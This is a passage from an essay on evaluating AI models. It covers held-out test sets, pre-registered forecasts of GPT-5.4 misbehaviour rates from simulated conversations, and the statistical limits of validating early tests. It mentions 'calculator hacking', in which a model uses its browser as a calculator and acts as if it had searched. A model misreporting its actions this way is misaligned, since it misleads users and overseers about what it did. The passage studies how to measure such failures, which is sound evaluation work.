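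Developers can act on a bad result and still have a useful test if they train with one set of tests and keep another set, preferably one that works differently, for checking the finished model. The second set will also gradually lose its value if they keep choosing whichever version of the model does best on it.

### Predictions registered in advance

Registering predictions before anyone knows the outcome would also be the best way to find out whether early tests hold for the system in use. Williams and colleagues did something close to this with simulated conversations. In March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts of how often it would misbehave in each of 20 ways. After the release they improved the simulation, and in April they registered new forecasts before looking at the data from real use.

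The simulation made better forecasts than OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts in six of the nine categories where both were possible. Overall, it did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. But it beat that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. If the simulated environment had matched the product exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

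These forecasts came from a finished model just before release. Early narrow tests need a harder trial, in which a developer runs the test on a small model or an early checkpoint, registers a prediction for the finished model, and keeps the test out of training. The developer should compare that prediction with the simple forecast that nothing will change. The comparison should also include models withheld because of a bad result, since leaving them out would hide the test's successes, much as dropping drugs after a bad hERG result hides that assay's successes.

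The main obstacle to answering this question is the small number of models. Suppose an early test predicts which of two finished models will misbehave more, and is right for 8 pairs out of 10. Someone who guessed would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so ten pairs would give only modest evidence. No developer trains enough large models in a year to get much further alone, and measuring more behaviours in each model does not make up for having few models. Several companies would have to register predictions in the same format and share the outcomes.

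Even then, very rare failures would be hard to test for. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. After release, developers could check a prediction about that failure against a much larger number of real conversations, provided they could recognise the failure.
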